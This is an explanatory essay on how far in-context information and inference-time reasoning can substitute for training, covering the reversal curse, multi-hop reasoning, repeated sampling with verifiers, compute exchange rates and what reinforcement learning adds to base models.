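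It took a great deal of training. Models usually memorise their training examples first and do badly on new ones, but they sometimes begin to succeed on new ones if training continues long afterwards. Researchers call this grokking. In a related task, the small transformer had memorised its training examples after 14,000 steps but had never got more than 9.2% of new examples right. It approached a perfect score on new examples only after about 50 times as many steps.

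The comparison is also unfair to the large models. The small model was trained only on these facts and can do nothing else, while the large models read them once. Wang and colleagues tested only answers in words, but a short program could solve the problem from the list of facts, so a current model that can write and run code might not need to reason through it.

*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) provides some evidence on later models from a different task. It put the facts for large arithmetic problems in the contexts of OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both reason at length before answering. Both models did worse than a model trained on the facts, and the gap widened as the problems grew. But the trained model had a special design with extra memory layers, and standard transformers trained on the same facts consistently failed. Training facts into the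 weights made deep reasoning about them possible in both experiments, but didn't guarantee it.

### Facts that work in only one direction

Models often can't use facts learned in ordinary training as flexibly as facts given in their context. Owain Evans's talk *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs* gives the example of Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. A model that reads in its context that she is his mother can easily name her son, but a model that learned the same sentence in training often can't. Evans's group trained models on descriptions of invented celebrities, such as the director of a made-up film, and then asked who directed it. The models gave the correct name no more probability than a random name from the same data, at every size from 330 million to 175 billion weights.

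The way models are trained helps explain this failure, known as the reversal curse. Predicting the next token of "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" rewards the model for producing her name from his, but not his from hers. When the sentence is in the context, the model has access to both names at once and can copy whichever one answers the question.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li used invented biographies to test how well a model can use facts learned in training. They trained a model on everyone's biography and on questions about some of the people, then asked the same kinds of questions about the rest. The model could give a person's birth month perfectly. But after 25,000 practice questions, it couldn't classify the month as even or odd unless it output the month first. Asked to compare two people on an attribute with 100 ranked values, it did barely better than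 guessing, even after 2.5 million practice questions. It could almost never identify a person from their details, whatever the model's size or training, unless the training text also put the details before the name.

GPT-4 had similar weaknesses. It gave the correct birth date for 99% of a set of celebrities, but correctly answered whether they were born in an even month only 50.7% of the time. Given a celebrity's birth date, birthplace and occupation, it named the celebrity 42% of the time. With famous Chinese couplets, it produced the second line from the first 66.5% of the time, but the first from the second only 7.3% of the time.

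Writing out a chain of thought solves part of the problem by putting stored knowledge into the context, where the model can use it more flexibly. Once the model has written "October", for example, it can easily tell that the month is even-numbered. A chain of thought helps less when the model has to find a name, because there is no obvious first step to write down. The model could list candidates and check each one, but only if it already had some idea whom to list.

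### Combining stored facts

Models also have trouble combining two stored facts in a single step. In the grokking experiments, Wang and colleagues trained their transformer on facts such as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", along with some of the conclusions that follow from pairs of facts. It eventually learned to draw new conclusions from facts that had already appeared in other pairs, but it got none right when it had seen the facts only separately, even after 2 million training steps.

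The model identified Michelle in its lower layers and looked up her birth year in its upper layers, so it needed a second copy of each birth year in the upper layers. Training had put a copy there only for people who had appeared in the middle of a pair. Comparing two ages avoids this problem because the lower layers can look up both at the same time. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) adds that a grokked model may reason about new facts less well than expected, even when it has the right internal mechanism.

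*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found a similar pattern in full-sized models. Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o couldn't combine two invented facts learned through fine-tuning, but they could sometimes combine one such fact with a fact learned in pretraining. Most facts in pretraining data appear many times and in many wordings, which may leave them in a more usable form.

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) compared context and weights directly, using questions such as what year the director of *Jaws* was born. They switched reasoning off and used a question only if the model could answer each part separately. On questions that combine two facts, models from DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron got 37–64% right from memory. When the prompt stated the facts, with invented names so that memory couldn't help, the models got 100%. Supplying information in the prompt wasn't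 always enough, though. Given a random network as a list of links, the same models could almost always name a neighbour of a given point, but could name a point two links away only 9–40% of the time.

Models did best when they had the facts both in their weights and in the prompt. On questions that combined six facts, they answered 2–6% correctly from memory, 4–29% when the prompt supplied the facts with invented names, and 36–71% when it used the real names. The size of the gap between real and invented names suggests that already knowing the facts helped the models use them, although real names may also be easier to keep track of. If prior knowledge does help, a model that relies entirely on lookup would be at a disadvantage even with a perfect search engine.

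The newest models combine stored facts much better than earlier models do. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that, without writing out intermediate steps, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-fact questions and 34% of three-fact questions, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reports a limit of roughly four or five facts for GPT-6 Astra and two or three for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

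One question in that test started from Belgrade. The model had to recall which inventor the city's airport honours, count the letters in his surname and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Astra answered correctly every time, and Sol 30% of the time. When the question identified Belgrade only as the last capital downstream on the longest river that flows through Einstein's birthplace, Astra's score fell to 20% and Sol's to zero.

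The test was informal and had only 24 questions, but its author made up many of them, so Astra is unlikely to have seen the answers.

The post suggests that Astra benefits from a looped design. A second pass would let a model look up Michelle's birth year in the same layers where it looked up Barack's wife. But looping alone doesn't seem to be enough. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) found that a standard transformer and a looped one both answered almost no two-fact questions when the linking person had never appeared in a practice question. Two versions of a new looped design answered nearly all of them after training only on the answers. When the new design trained on every token, as language models do, its accuracy rose and then declined.

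### Reasoning over the data before training on it

The comparison between context and weights is cleanest when both are given the same information. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on invented documents or put the documents in its context, then tested what the model could infer. On reversed facts about fictional celebrities, its accuracy was nearly perfect with the documents in context and close to zero after fine-tuning.

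Context had a smaller advantage on a larger set of facts about 110 kinds of animals and objects, in which the team replaced the real words with nonsense so that pretraining couldn't help. The fine-tuned model did better than chance on reversals in this set, probably because other facts pointed to the same answer. For example, learning that eagles have wings could also help the model connect eagles with birds. Supplying the facts in context still worked better for reversals and for conclusions drawn from two facts. Neither method did well on categories for which the documents stated only one fact.

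The researchers then used the model's ability to reason in context to improve its training data. They asked a model to rephrase and reverse each sentence. They also put the whole set of documents in the model's context and asked it to write out what followed from each document combined with the others. Fine-tuning on the original documents plus these inferences closed most of the gap, and in many cases the fine-tuned model did better than the model with the documents in context.

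Everything in the added text followed from the original documents, so it contained no new information about the invented world. It made the existing information easier to use by spelling out conclusions the model would otherwise have had to work out. Reasoning produced these conclusions, and training stored them in the weights so that the model didn't have to derive them again for every question.

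All the main experiments used one model, and the nonsense words may have made reading in context harder than with real documents. But others have had similar results. Morris describes training a model on a 3M financial report until it had memorised the text perfectly. When asked for a poem about the company's year, the model replied "The passage of a passage is a poem" and stopped. He recommends generating a large variety of questions, summaries and connections from a document and training on those instead. In one experiment he cites, a model trained this way overtook GPT-4 on questions about a small collection of texts, after training on between 100 million and a billion tokens of generated text.

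The reversal failures are therefore weak evidence against storing knowledge in weights. They show that a model learns little from reading a fact once in one form, and that better training data can fix much of the problem. This fix requires a lot of extra computation before the model is used.

### Whether notes amount to learning

A model that can look things up can also consult notes it wrote during earlier tasks. *When Memories Get Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that notes and long contexts can replace changes to the weights for most practical purposes. After each task, the model would write a few short memories to keep in its context permanently, such as "this company prefers German", and longer documentation to consult when needed.

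The post roughly estimates how long a context window could keep storing new memories. Suppose the context holds a million tokens and a task needs half of it, which leaves 500,000 for memories. At ten tasks a day and 1,000 tokens of new memories per task, the space lasts 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which can take over the notes and condense them. According to the post, current memory systems are weak because models are poor at writing and using notes, and it proposes RL to make them better at it.

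It also concedes that real gains in intelligence would come only with the next trained model, which is close to the weak form of the claim. The note about German works because the model learned German in training, and no 1,000-token note could teach German to a model that hadn't. Notes can supply facts about a model's situation and indicate which of its abilities to use, and this may cover most of what an assistant has to learn at work. They are much less suited to teaching a skill that takes thousands of examples to learn.

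Morris takes the other side, though he accepts that a model could in principle read a whole collection and reason about it for each question. He objects that this costs too much and that models get less reliable as their contexts fill up, even before they reach their limit. He cites a test in which performance had dropped severely by about 10,000 tokens of mostly irrelevant material, though newer models may do better.

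The cost comes largely from memory. For every token in its context, a standard transformer keeps two lists of numbers in each layer so that later tokens can refer back to it. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each list contains 1,024 numbers of two bytes each. One token therefore takes

$$2 \times 32 \times 1{,}024 \times 2 = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes}$$

or about 131 kilobytes. A context of 128,000 tokens, roughly a long book, takes 16.8 gigabytes. That is slightly more than the model's own weights, which take 16, although the text itself is only about half a megabyte.

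Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used to run such models, has 80 gigabytes of memory. After loading an 8-billion-weight Llama model, it has room for nearly 490 users with 1,000 tokens each, but only three with 128,000. Morris reports that the model's peak output on one H100 falls from 10,000 tokens per second at the shorter length to 130 at the longer one. Some newer architectures need far less memory for each token, but they may make it harder for the model to find and use details in a long text.

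Weights are much more compact, and all users share them. At the 0.6 bits per byte that Greene measured for news, the half-megabyte book contains about 300,000 bits that a good model couldn't already predict. At 2 bits per weight, that would fit in 150,000 weights, or 0.3 megabytes. Training doesn't store a single document this efficiently, but even if it were thousands of times less efficient, the book would still take less space in the weights than in the context.

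Whether lookup or training takes less computation then depends on how often people ask about the book. Reading 128,000 tokens takes a model with 8 billion weights at least $2 \times 10^{15}$ operations. Training it on 100 million tokens of generated material, the low end of the range Morris mentions, takes about $5 \times 10^{18}$, as much as reading the book 2,400 times. The break-even point is higher than that, because generating the material also takes computation, and because a company can save the model's processed copy of the book and reuse it for later questions. For one customer's files, or for facts that change every week, lookup is likely to take less computation. Training makes more sense for knowledge that a model uses in millions of conversations, such as German or organic chemistry.

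## How much training a given amount of reasoning can replace

A model with less training can partly make up for it by attempting a question many times or thinking about it for longer. If ten times as much thinking improved results as much as ten times as much training, a developer could choose whichever was cheaper. Researchers have measured something close to this on some tasks, but on others extra thinking barely helped. How much training it can replace depends mainly on how likely the weaker model is to answer correctly in one attempt, and on whether there is a way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

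### How many attempts it takes

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, which is why pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. Solving for $k$ gives the number of attempts needed for a chance $q$ of at least one success:

$$k = \frac{\ln(1-q)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

If each attempt succeeds with a small probability $p$, a model needs about $2.3/p$ attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success. A model that succeeds 1% of the time needs about 230 attempts, and one that succeeds once in a million needs about 2.3 million. At $p = 0$ every attempt fails, so no number of attempts is enough.

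A language model gives at least a tiny probability to every possible text, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually produce any answer. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Bradley Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested models with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, which is pass@k averaged over the problems. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the coverage of Google's small model Gemma-2B rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. Eight models from the open Pythia family, the largest with 12 billion weights, solved none of the problems. The researchers suspect that Pythia's training included too little code.

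Gemma improved more than 300-fold, but 10,000 attempts would have solved about 86% of the problems if it had had a 0.02% chance on each one. Its few successes must have been concentrated on a small number of problems. Suppose a model has a 10% chance on half the problems in a test and a one-in-a-million chance on the rest, for an average of about 5%. If it had a 5% chance on every problem, 45 attempts would solve 90% of them. On the mixed test, 45 attempts solve nearly all of the easier half and almost none of the harder half, and reaching 90% takes about 1.6 million attempts.

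*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses this unevenness to explain a regularity in the data. On any single problem, the chance of failure falls exponentially as attempts increase. Over a whole set, coverage improves much more slowly, roughly as

$$-\ln(\text{average pass@}k) \approx a\,k^{-b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the results. The slow improvement comes from the many problems on which the model has a tiny chance of success.

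### From pretraining loss to attempts

Pretraining raises $p$, and a simplified calculation shows how large the effect could be. It assumes that a problem has exactly one correct solution, 100 tokens long, and that a better base model improves on every token of it by the average amount. The loss of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.91 nats per token for GPT-4 to 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Over 100 tokens, the difference of 0.15 adds up to 15 nats, so the newer model would be about 3.3 million ($e^{15}$) times more likely to produce the solution on each attempt. If the newer model succeeded 1% of the time and needed 230 attempts, the older one would need about 750 million. For a solution of 1,000 tokens, the factor would be about $10^{65}$, which is too large for any computer to make up by sampling.

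The average doesn't carry over directly to any one solution. If it did, pretraining would be irreplaceable for any long piece of work. OpenAI measured the loss on code its own engineers wrote, but most problems have many correct solutions, and the chance of success is the total probability of all of them. A model that is poor at guessing which variable names an engineer chose may still write a working program with different names. RL and a chain of thought also change the probabilities, which is how o3 could do much better than GPT-4o with almost the same pretraining loss.

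Average loss also doesn't show how the loss is distributed across problems. Suppose two models are tested on 100 problems with one solution each. The first gives every solution a probability of 13.5%, a loss of 2 nats per solution. The second gives 90 solutions a probability of almost 100% and the other ten a probability of about two in a billion, a loss of 20 nats each, so it also averages about 2 nats. With one attempt per problem, the first model solves about 14 problems and the second solves 90. With 50 attempts per problem, the first solves practically all of them and the second still solves 90.

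Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, therefore replace the average with what they call the coverage profile:

$$\text{Cov}_N = \Pr\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat{\pi}(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

Here $x$ is a question, $y$ is an answer drawn from the distribution $\pi$ behind the training data, and $\hat{\pi}$ is the model. The profile is the share of these answers that the model makes at least $N$ times less likely than $\pi$ does. A low value is provably necessary and sufficient for picking the best of about $N$ samples to work well, provided that the training data contain good answers.

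The loss alone gives only a weak guarantee about how many samples are enough. If the model's loss on a whole answer exceeds a perfect predictor's by $D$ nats, about $e^{D/\varepsilon}$ samples are enough to keep the failure rate near $\varepsilon$. With $D = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 10\%$, that is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million samples. The second model would need roughly that many for its ten hard problems. $D$ usually grows with the length of the answer, so by this formula the number of samples would grow exponentially with length.

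In practice, coverage does not always follow excess loss. Chen and colleagues trained models on a reasoning task about graphs and found that excess loss grew in proportion to the length of the answer, while coverage did not get worse. They also found that coverage could get worse during training even as excess loss kept falling. The factor of 3.3 million is therefore best read as an illustration of how much reasoning it can take to replace training, not as an estimate of what GPT-4 would need to match its successor.

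### Recognising the right answer

A correct attempt helps only if it can be told apart from the incorrect ones. Brown and colleagues gave competition mathematics problems to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. With 100 attempts per problem, the model reached a correct final answer at least once on 82.9% of the problems, and with 10,000 attempts it did so on 98.44%. The researchers then tried to pick out the correct answers by majority vote or with a reward model, a model trained to score answers. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

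Voting stops improving accuracy because it selects the model's most common answer, whether or not it is correct. If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

Correct attempts are easier to pick out for programs and formal proofs, because a machine can check them. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, a DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% for a total of $10.80, while one attempt with GPT-4o fixed 24% for $39. These results assume that the tests used for scoring can also be used to choose among the attempts, but such tests are often unavailable for a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

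Tests can also miss mistakes. Suppose that on a given problem a model writes a correct program with probability $p$ and a faulty program that passes the tests anyway with probability $f$. If it keeps trying until a program passes, and correct programs always pass, the chance that the accepted program is correct is

$$\Pr[\text{correct} \mid \text{passes}] = \frac{p}{p+f}$$

Because the number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula, more attempts can't raise accuracy above 80% when $p$ is 20% and $f$ is 5%. This model could therefore never match one that gets 85% right the first time. On a harder problem, with $p$ at 1% and $f$ still at 5%, five out of six accepted programs would be faulty.

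Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this ceiling in real models. They accepted or rejected programs using the original tests of HumanEval, a set of simple programming tasks, then checked the accepted programs with a much more thorough set of tests. Weaker models produced more faulty programs that passed the original tests. Many of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

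The team then subtracted points for each faulty program submitted. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even though computation carried no penalty, and it could be zero for weak models when the penalty for faulty programs was high. Later attempts go to problems on which earlier ones failed. These tend to be harder, and a program that passes the tests on a harder problem is more likely to be faulty. Much of the effect came from tasks with especially poor tests, so better tests would raise the ceiling. A proof checker such as Lean removes the ceiling because it accepts no false proofs, and then only a very small $p$ limits what more attempts can do.

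A judge that gives scores instead of a pass or fail causes a similar problem. Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, analysed an exactly solvable case. A model learns a linear relationship from noisy examples and makes $k$ random guesses at a new value, and a judge favours the guesses closest to its own estimate. If the judge is perfect and always takes the closest guess, the squared error falls as $1/k^2$, because the nearest of $k$ guesses is typically about $1/k$ as far from the true value as a single guess. If the judge's estimate is badly wrong, more guesses help at first, but beyond some number they mainly give the judge more chances to pick a guess that matches its error. They found the same pattern when Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered school mathematics problems and a weak model judged the answers.

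In the same model, with an accurate judge and an easy task, doubling the guesses cuts the error to a quarter, while doubling the training examples hardly changes it. As the task gets noisier, extra examples help more and the advantage of guessing shrinks. A linear model can't tell us the rate at which guesses replace training examples in language models, but it shows that this rate can depend on the task's difficulty even when the judge is perfect.

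### Measured exchange rates

The poker result, in which twenty seconds of search did as much as a 100,000-fold increase in model size and training, is an extreme case. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) found a more even exchange in Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 models with AlphaZero's method and varied how much they searched during play. On a 9 × 9 board, each tenfold increase in training cut the search needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about 15, down to a minimum of a single position.

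Two years later, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) surveyed several techniques for trading training compute against inference compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their rule of thumb that each technique can cut one by about a factor of ten while raising the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten. When answers are easy to check, repeated sampling can cut training compute by up to a factor of 1,000, but it requires a million times more inference compute. When answers are hard to check, the limit is a tenfold cut in training compute for about 28 times more inference compute.

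Even a one-for-one exchange would bring diminishing returns. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use a published formula for the loss that a well-planned training run reaches with $C$ operations:

$$L = 1070\,C^{-0.155} + 1.7$$

The 1.7 is a floor that no amount of training removes. Each tenfold increase in $C$ cuts the part above the floor by about 30%. If thinking simply multiplies the effect of training, as they take Villalobos and Atkinson to propose, each tenfold increase in thinking also cuts what remains above the floor by about 30%, so the gains get smaller each time.

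Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, made the best-known comparison for language models. They pitted a version of Google's PaLM 2 against a model about 14 times larger on competition mathematics, with the same total budget for pretraining and inference. A model with $N$ weights takes about $6N$ operations for each training token and $2N$ for each token it writes. Making it $M$ times larger multiplies both costs by $M$. If the developer keeps the small model and spends the difference on thinking, the small model can write more tokens by a factor of

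$$M + 3(M-1)\frac{D_{\text{train}}}{D_{\text{inference}}}$$

where $D_{\text{train}}$ is the number of training tokens and $D_{\text{inference}}$ the number that the model would otherwise write over its whole period of use. The table shows this factor for the three cases they tested, with $M = 14$.

| Tokens written in use, per training token | Extra thinking the small model can afford |
|---|---|
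| 0.16 | 258 times |
| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 | 16 times |

A small model can therefore do far more thinking per question if it is lightly used than if it is heavily used. With light use, the small model with extra thinking generally outperformed the larger model on easy and medium questions, and on some hard ones. With heavy use, it still did better on easy questions but worse on hard ones. Extra thinking helped very little on the hardest questions.

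Snell and colleagues sorted the questions by how often the small model answered them correctly in 2,048 attempts, so the hard questions were those on which it had a low $p$. They chose mathematics because they expected the model to have the necessary knowledge already, but they still had to fine-tune it before it could revise its answers or check its steps. The larger model answered each question once, without extra reasoning. It would have been harder to beat if it had also used extra reasoning.

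Rates are similar for more recent models. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared models by training compute. To score 70% on the science test GPQA Diamond, the leading models trained with around $10^{24}$ operations used 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with around $10^{25}$ used 111,300. He estimates that a model with a tenth of the training compute needs about 25 times more inference (1.4 orders of magnitude), but these two token counts differ by a factor of only 14.

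The token count also overstates how much more computation the smaller models need. Under the usual rule for planning a training run, a model with ten times the training compute has about three times as many weights, so each of its tokens takes about three times as much computation. The smaller models would then need 14 times the tokens but only about 4.5 times the computation. The comparison is rough because it pools models from different companies and dates, and newer training methods may account for part of the gap.

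A cleaner comparison uses OpenAI's two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which came out on the same day. The larger one took nine times as much computation to train and scored higher at every token budget. It also gained about five times as much from each additional token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more per token on tau2-bench. Ruiloba Portilla found that larger models tended to gain more per token on harder tests. He also found that scores eventually levelled off in every half-year he examined, although newer models could usually use more tokens before that happened.

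A chain of thought takes up memory alongside the weights, so longer reasoning also has to be weighed against a larger model when memory is limited. Kim, Ewer and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Bits Are Equal*, tested Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion weights, mainly on competition mathematics. With about 2.6 gigabytes of memory, a model with 1.7 billion weights and 6,000 tokens of thinking did better than one with 0.6 billion weights and 18,000 tokens. Extra memory helped more as weights until the weights took up about 4.2 gigabytes, the size of a 4-billion-weight model at 8 bits per weight. Only above that size was it better to use the extra memory for longer thinking, and only there was voting among several answers worth the memory.

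The best use of memory also depended on the subject. For mathematics and programming, it was usually better to store fewer weights more precisely. For GPQA Diamond, which requires more knowledge, it was better to store more weights at only 4 bits each, perhaps because more weights can hold more facts. These results assume that one user has the whole model. When many users share one copy of the weights on a server, larger weights take up less additional memory per user.

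### Why the rate gets worse on long problems

Eliassi-Rad's team found that the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1-Distill models declines exponentially as a problem grows, so a small model quickly falls behind. When the models added up lists of whole numbers between 0 and 100, the chance of a correct total was roughly $e^{-n/\nu}$, where $n$ is the length of the list and $\nu$ is a constant for each model. The constant was 26.4 for the model with 1.5 billion weights and 363.5 for the one with 70 billion. The table applies this formula to both models, leaving out the fitted curves' starting and final levels.

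| Numbers to add | Small model's chance per attempt | Attempts for a 90% chance | Large model's chance per attempt | Attempts for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15% | 15 | 87% | 2 |
| 100 | 2.3% | about 100 | 76% | 2 |
| 200 | 1 in 2,000 | about 4,500 | 58% | 3 |
| 400 | 1 in 3.8 million | about 8.8 million | 33% | 6 |

Each token from the large model costs about 47 times as much, and its correct solutions were not systematically shorter. With 50 numbers, the small model therefore costs about a sixth as much as the large one. With 100 they cost about the same, and with 200 the large model costs about a thirtieth as much as the small one. Doubling the length of the list squares the chance of success, which reduces an already small chance by a large factor. An exchange rate between these two models is therefore meaningful only for a given problem length.

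Instead of starting again after every mistake, the small model could add the 400 numbers in 16 blocks of 25 and check each block before moving on. By the same formula, it would get each block right 39% of the time. With a reliable check, it would therefore need about 41 attempts at blocks on average, plus the work of adding the subtotals, rather than millions of attempts at the whole sum. This is a strong argument for organised search over blind repetition, but it applies only to problems that divide into steps that can be checked.

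The exact numbers matter less than the exponential decline, because the R1-Distill models come from two families of base models and a calculator would do the sums better than any of them.

### Paying once and paying every time

Exchange rates compare a multiple of reasoning compute with a multiple of training compute, but the underlying amounts differ enormously. A long answer from a model with 90 billion weights might take $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ operations, while training the model might take $10^{24}$. A developer could use a million times as many operations on one important question and still use only 0.25% as many as training took. Even a very poor exchange rate can therefore be worth accepting for a single question, as long as extra reasoning keeps helping.

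The comparison changes when many people use the model. Let model B take more training than model A but less computation per answer. If $T$ is the cost of training and $c$ the cost of each answer, B's extra training pays for itself after

$$Q = \frac{T_B - T_A}{c_A - c_B}$$

questions. Say that A has 90 billion weights and took $10^{24}$ operations to train, while B has 290 billion and took $10^{25}$. At the measured rate of 14 tokens to one, A might write 14,000 tokens where B writes 1,000. An answer then costs $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ operations from A and $5.8 \times 10^{14}$ from B, so the extra $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations of training pay off after about 4.6 billion questions. A service that answers a billion questions a day would get there in five days, and a research group that asks a thousand a day would take more than 12,000 years. If A needed only three times as many tokens, its answers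 would cost slightly less than B's and the extra training would never pay for itself.

Epoch AI calculates how best to split a total budget between training and inference. If a lab spends 1 unit on training and 100 on inference, and training ten times more lets it cut inference tenfold, it can get the same performance for 10 + 10 = 20 units instead of 101. More generally, if $\beta$ orders of magnitude of extra training save $\alpha$ orders of magnitude of inference, the smallest total budget puts a fraction $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ into training. If a tenfold increase in training saves a factor of 14 in inference, that fraction is about 54%. The best split doesn't change much with the exact rate, but the calculation assumes that training can replace inference at some rate, which may not be true on hard problems. It also requires a forecast of how much people will use the model. *Test-Time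 Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) therefore chooses a model's size, its training data and the number of samples per question together.

Extra computation during use can also cancel out a saving in training. *There Is No Free Loop* (2026) turned a trained model with 0.8 billion weights into a looped one and continued its pretraining. After 5 billion tokens, an ordinary copy needed about 18% more text to catch up. Looping increased the computation needed for training by 16% to 25%, depending on how it is counted, so the saving in text roughly offset the increase. But the looped model also needs extra computation for every token it produces for users.

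In October 2026, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck varied both budgets directly in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, using test-time training instead of a chain of thought. They trained two small models, VARC and TRM, to solve ARC puzzles, in which a few pairs of coloured grids demonstrate a rule. They tested each model with and without pretraining on 400 practice puzzles, and each trained briefly on a new puzzle's demonstrations before answering it. VARC solved at most 35.5% of the test puzzles without pretraining and 40.0% with it. TRM solved 19.6% without pretraining and 37.5% with it.

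VARC could therefore do without most of what pretraining provided, but its weights still had to change for every puzzle. The larger of the two test-time budgets took about half an hour per puzzle on one A100 chip, more than ten times as long as the smaller one, and the resulting weight changes were discarded before the next puzzle. After about 430 puzzles, this repeated training had used as many examples as the largest pretraining run.

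## What reinforcement learning adds to a fixed pretrained model

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's capabilities index, although the two models had almost the same pretraining loss. RL may have taught o3 new abilities or made it better at using abilities its base model already had. Some of the gain may come from o3's much longer answers. If RL can only bring out what pretraining put into the weights, the base model limits how far RL can go, as the strong form of the claim implies. But a company could use RL to make up for weaker pretraining if RL can teach new abilities.

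### When a base model overtakes its RL version

One way to look for new abilities is to give the base model and the RL-trained model many attempts at each problem and compare their pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. If RL has taught the model to solve problems that the base model cannot solve at all, the RL-trained model should have the higher pass@k however large k is. If RL has only made existing solutions more likely, the base model should catch up as k grows, because it will eventually produce the solutions it seldom reaches.

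Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open base models with versions trained further by RL. For mathematics, they used base models with 7 to 32 billion weights and RL versions that other teams had trained from them. Both got the same prompts, without worked examples. The RL versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every set of problems after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version when both had 128 attempts. The pattern was the same in programming and in mathematics problems with pictures.

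A hypothetical test of 100 problems shows how the curves can cross. The base model has a 10% chance per attempt on 80 of them and no chance on the rest. After RL, the model has a 70% chance on 60 problems and no chance on the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves 8 on average and the RL model solves 42. With 14 attempts, the RL model solves practically all of its 60, but the base model solves about 62, and with 50 attempts it solves nearly 80. RL has made the model far more reliable on most problems, but it can no longer solve 20 that it used to solve occasionally.

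The way RL changes the weights helps explain such losses. GRPO, the main algorithm in these experiments, samples several attempts at each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If every attempt fails, none scores above the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has only about an 8% chance of at least one success in eight attempts. Meanwhile, training on easier problems shifts probability towards approaches that work on them, and possibly away from the unusual approach that a harder problem needs. In one of Yue and colleagues' runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

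RL also makes a model's answers less varied, but this only partly explains why the RL version solves fewer problems than the base model at large k. It still solved fewer when the researchers made its sampling random enough for its answers to be as varied as the base model's.

A model given hundreds of attempts will get some answers right by luck, so researchers read the chains of thought behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In one set of school mathematics problems, there were 25 that the base model answered correctly in less than 5% of its attempts, and for 24 of them at least one chain of thought was sound. Guessing is an even less likely explanation for correct solutions in programming, where a solution has to pass every test.

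### What the crossing implies

Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what current RL methods can achieve. On a set of competition problems, the base model solved nearly all the problems that the RL version solved. The base model also assigned the RL version's answers about as much probability per token as it assigned the likelier of its own answers, although Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems.

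By contrast, a 7-billion-weight model fine-tuned on chains of thought from DeepSeek's R1, a stronger model, solved clearly more problems than its base model at every k. Training after pretraining can therefore widen the range of problems a model can solve. But the new solutions came from R1, which had its own, much larger pretraining, so this is weak evidence that a developer could skip pretraining altogether.

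The crossing matters less to people who use the models than it may seem. A correct answer among 256 is little use to someone who can't recognise it, and Brown and colleagues found that in mathematics, methods that choose an answer by voting or scoring hardly improved after the first 100 attempts. RL uses an answer key during training, but the finished model doesn't need one. This is a gain in capability, even if the base model could have produced every answer.

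Making existing solutions more likely can also make a practically impossible task feasible. Suppose a task takes 100 steps. If the base model gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes the whole task about once in 38,000 attempts. If RL raises its reliability to 99% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time. At 200 steps, the base model would succeed about once in 1.4 billion attempts and the RL version 13% of the time. Nobody would sample a base model a billion times, so for long tasks it matters little in practice whether RL adds a new ability or makes an old one much more reliable.

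### Longer RL runs

The experiments also don't show what more RL would do. The RL versions came from fairly small training runs on narrow sets of problems. One of the programming models trained for 832 steps on 12,000 problems. Yue and colleagues say they don't know whether much longer training would make a model surpass its base model, and they suggest that better exploration and tasks with many rounds of interaction might.

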